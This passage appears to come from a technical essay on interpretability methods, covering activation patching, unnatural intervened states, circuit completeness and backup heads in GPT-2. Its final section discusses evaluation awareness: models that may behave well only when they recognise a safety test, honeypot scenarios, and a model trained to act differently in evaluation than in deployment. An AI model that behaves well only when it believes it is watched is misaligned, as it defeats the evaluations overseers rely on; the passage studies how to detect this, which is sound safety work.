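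Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction shrinks as the two prompts become more alike, and disappears if the later network is linear between them. When the prompts differ only in whether a noun is singular or plural, the two rankings of heads in GPT-2 small correlate at 0.996. On IOI with three unrelated names, the correlation is 0.51, and in GPT-2 medium only 0.15.

Similar prompts make the rankings agree more closely, but they also hide the effects of some heads. If the corrupted IOI prompt only swaps the two names, it still contains a repeated name, and the correlation rises to 0.92. But none of the circuit's induction heads then ranks in the top 26, although one ranks second with the three-name prompts.

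### States that no input produces

Even a carefully chosen replacement can create a combination of values that the network never produces on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. If a network's natural states fill a disc of radius 1 centered at the origin, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc.

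A difference between intervened and natural activations may be harmless if later layers ignore it, but it can also activate what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway. They describe a small network that chooses class A when the sum of three units is above zero. Natural inputs never activate the third unit. Shifting either of two class B inputs by the average difference between the classes changes the decision to A, as expected. But for one of them, the third unit is entirely responsible, so the change depends on a pathway that the network doesn't use on natural inputs.

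*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) identifies a version of this problem in experiments that patch a single direction. Suppose a state has two coordinates. The first differs between prompts but has no effect on the answer. The second would change the answer, but it is always 0. Prompt A gives (−1, 0) and prompt B gives (1, 0). Patching the diagonal direction from B into A moves A's state to (0, 1), which changes the answer. The researcher might conclude that the diagonal stores the information, even though the network uses neither coordinate to tell the prompts apart.

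Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted pathways in four language models that were silent on every test prompt, so they knew which interventions depended on those pathways. Measuring how far an altered state lay from natural ones did little to identify these interventions, and on one task two common distance measures did worse than guessing. Rerunning the intervention with each later neuron limited to the range it has in normal runs that give the same answer worked better. If much of the margin disappeared, the intervention had relied on abnormal activity. The test worked well except when every neuron stayed within its usual range and only the combination was unusual.

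In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their usual range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one method on one task, but that method searches for a direction that changes the answer and avoids the direction the model mainly uses. Ordinary activation patching is less likely to find such a direction by chance.

The same question applies to self-repair, because a component that restores the answer after an ablation may be doing something it never does otherwise. Rushing and Nanda observed that the backup heads in the IOI circuit sometimes move names on ordinary text, which is evidence that those heads don't do this only after an ablation. Liu and Chen's test could provide more evidence, but they limit only MLP neurons, so someone would have to extend it to attention heads.

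### Testing whether a circuit is complete

Reproducing the model's answer is weak evidence that a circuit is complete. If the model contains two identical circuits that each suffice for the task, either one alone will reproduce the answer every time, so a researcher could find one and miss the other.

Wang and colleagues designed the incompleteness measure, which Gong and colleagues also used, to catch such cases. A complete circuit should match the full model whichever of the circuit's heads are removed from both. In the example, removing the whole known circuit leaves nothing in the researcher's account, but the full model still works because it has the other circuit. The IOI circuit has 26 heads, so there are 2²⁶, or about 67 million, subsets to check.

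When Wang and colleagues removed random subsets of heads or whole groups, such as all the name-movers, from both the circuit and the model, the two had similar margins. But when they searched for subsets that would make the margins differ, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original margin. Most of these subsets mixed heads from several groups and had no obvious interpretation.

The simpler test, comparing each circuit's margin with the model's, would have favored a smaller circuit without any backup or negative heads. That circuit came within 0.1 of the model's margin, while the full 26-head circuit was 0.46 away. Leaving out both the backup heads and the negative heads, which oppose the answer, can make an incomplete circuit look more accurate.

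Vaidyanathan and colleagues also found that removing the circuit's 26 heads lowers the margin by 4.75, but removing all 144 heads in the model lowers it by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit add 1.44 to the margin when the circuit is intact and subtract about 1.08 when it has been removed. So it makes little sense to ask how much the rest of the network contributes without specifying whether the circuit is intact.

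### A worked case: is this head a backup?

Testing the claim that head 2 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small is a backup for the three name-movers takes at least four runs on each prompt: the intact model, the model without the name-movers, the model without head 2, and the model without any of the four heads. These runs show the effect of removing head 2 with and without the name-movers, which is the comparison that conditional co-ablation uses.

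| Cost with the name-movers working | Cost with them gone | What the researcher can write |
|---|---|---|
| About zero | Positive | The head backs up the name-movers and contributes little while they work |
| Positive | Larger | The head already helps, and helps more without them |
| Positive | The same | The head helps, but not as a backup |
| Negative | Positive | The head opposes the answer, then supports it when they're gone |
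| Negative | About zero | The head is an opponent and can't replace them |
| About zero | About zero | These prompts show no role for the head |

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ran this comparison on 1,000 pairs of prompts, using replacement values from prompts with three unrelated names. Removing head 2 reduced performance by 0.05 with the name-movers working and by 0.31 without them. Head 2 therefore fits the first or second row, depending on whether 0.05 counts as zero.

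Other heads on the original list of eight backups gave different results. For head 0 in layer 9 and heads 1 and 10 in layer 10, the measured effect changed by at most 0.02, so on this measure they aren't backups for the name-movers, although they behave much like name-movers. The effect for head 2 in layer 11 went from −0.36 to 0.24, which puts it in the fourth row. The effect for head 6 in layer 10, about which Gong and colleagues and Ahmad and colleagues seem to disagree, rose by 0.10. The largest of these changes, from −1.25 to 0.27, was in the copy-suppression head, which nobody calls a backup.

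A careful report on head 2 might say: "On IOI prompts, removing this head lowers the average margin by 0.05 while the name-movers work and by 0.31 after we replace their outputs with those from three-name prompts." Stronger sentences need more runs:

- "The head writes the name itself" needs path patching from the head to the logits after removing the name-movers, because the 0.31 includes its effects on later heads.
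- "The head's response restores part of the margin" needs a run without the name-movers in which the head stays frozen at its intact output.
- "The head switches on" needs a series of partial removals on individual prompts.
- "The head does this in general" needs other prompts.

### Does repair change which components rank highest?

Rushing and Nanda expect ablation to rank components mostly correctly despite self-repair, because a few components matter far more than the rest. Suppose one head contributes ten times as much as another, and the network restores none of the smaller contribution. Ablation still ranks the two heads correctly as long as the network restores less than 90% of the larger contribution.

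This is a good argument for average effects on ordinary text, and it may be stronger for large models if the trend in Pythia holds. It also suggests using ablation for a first search, then measuring direct effects for the candidates near the cutoff.

Ranking components by noising fails on tasks like IOI, where repair can be nearly complete. It also assumes that the network compensates equally for all components, which isn't true of A and B in the toy circuit. Noising underrates backups even more. In GPT-2 small, the four backup heads that most resemble name-movers rank between 4th and 12th by denoising but between 15th and 128th by noising, so keeping only the top 26 by noising would exclude some of them.

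The argument also doesn't help anyone who needs to know whether a behaviour would survive the loss of a component. The order of the components is irrelevant to that question, and a single remaining route can be enough to preserve the behaviour.

### Suppressing a feature in a safety test

When safety researchers suppress a feature in a model and the model's behaviour stays the same, the result is as ambiguous as a small ablation effect.

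This matters for evaluation awareness, since a model that recognizes a safety test might behave well only because it's being tested. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that altering a model's awareness of being tested can change how readily it complies with harmful requests. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes a similar intervention in a pre-release safety assessment. The researchers inhibited internal representations of evaluation awareness and looked at the effects in longer audits and in honeypot scenarios, which give a model an apparent opportunity to misbehave.

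*Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that the intervention reduced how often the model said it was in a test and sometimes increased the rate of misaligned responses. If a random change of the same size doesn't produce this increase, the suppressed representations were probably helping to keep the model's behaviour aligned.

The cases without an increase are harder to interpret, though someone might cite them as reassurance. The model may behave well whether or not it represents the scenario as a test, or it may have recomputed, in a later layer or a few words later, that the scenario looked artificial. Fewer mentions of tests don't rule out the second explanation, because a model can represent something without it appearing in the output.

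The most useful further run would repeat the suppression and measure evaluation awareness in later layers and at later tokens, using a probe that played no part in choosing what to suppress. A probe is a simple classifier that reads information from a network's internal values. There are three main possibilities:

| Awareness after suppression | Behaviour | What the evaluator can write |
|---|---|---|
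| Returns | Unchanged | The test didn't remove awareness, so it can't show whether good behaviour depends on it |
| Stays low | Unchanged | In these scenarios, good behaviour doesn't seem to depend on the awareness that the probe detects |
| Stays low | Worse | Good behaviour depended at least partly on awareness, if control interventions don't have the same effect |

If awareness returns, the evaluator can suppress it at every later layer and token and run the scenarios again. But a stronger intervention is more likely to damage the model or push it into a state no input would produce, so the evaluator should check that the model can still do ordinary tasks, and apply random changes of equal size for comparison.

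Even if awareness stays low, the probe might have missed another form of it. A positive control, which tests a model whose behaviour is known to depend on evaluation awareness, would help. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained such a model to add type hints (labels for the kinds of data in a program) more often during evaluation than in deployment. Suppressing evaluation awareness made the model write code during evaluations as it would in deployment, even though the researchers had derived their intervention from the model as it was before this training.

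An evaluator could train a copy of the model under test to have a similar harmless coding habit, then apply the same suppression to the copy. If the habit persisted, an unchanged rate of misbehaviour in the original model would be very weak evidence. If the habit disappeared, the unchanged rate would be better evidence but not proof, because the original model might recognize a honeypot by cues that the habit doesn't depend on.
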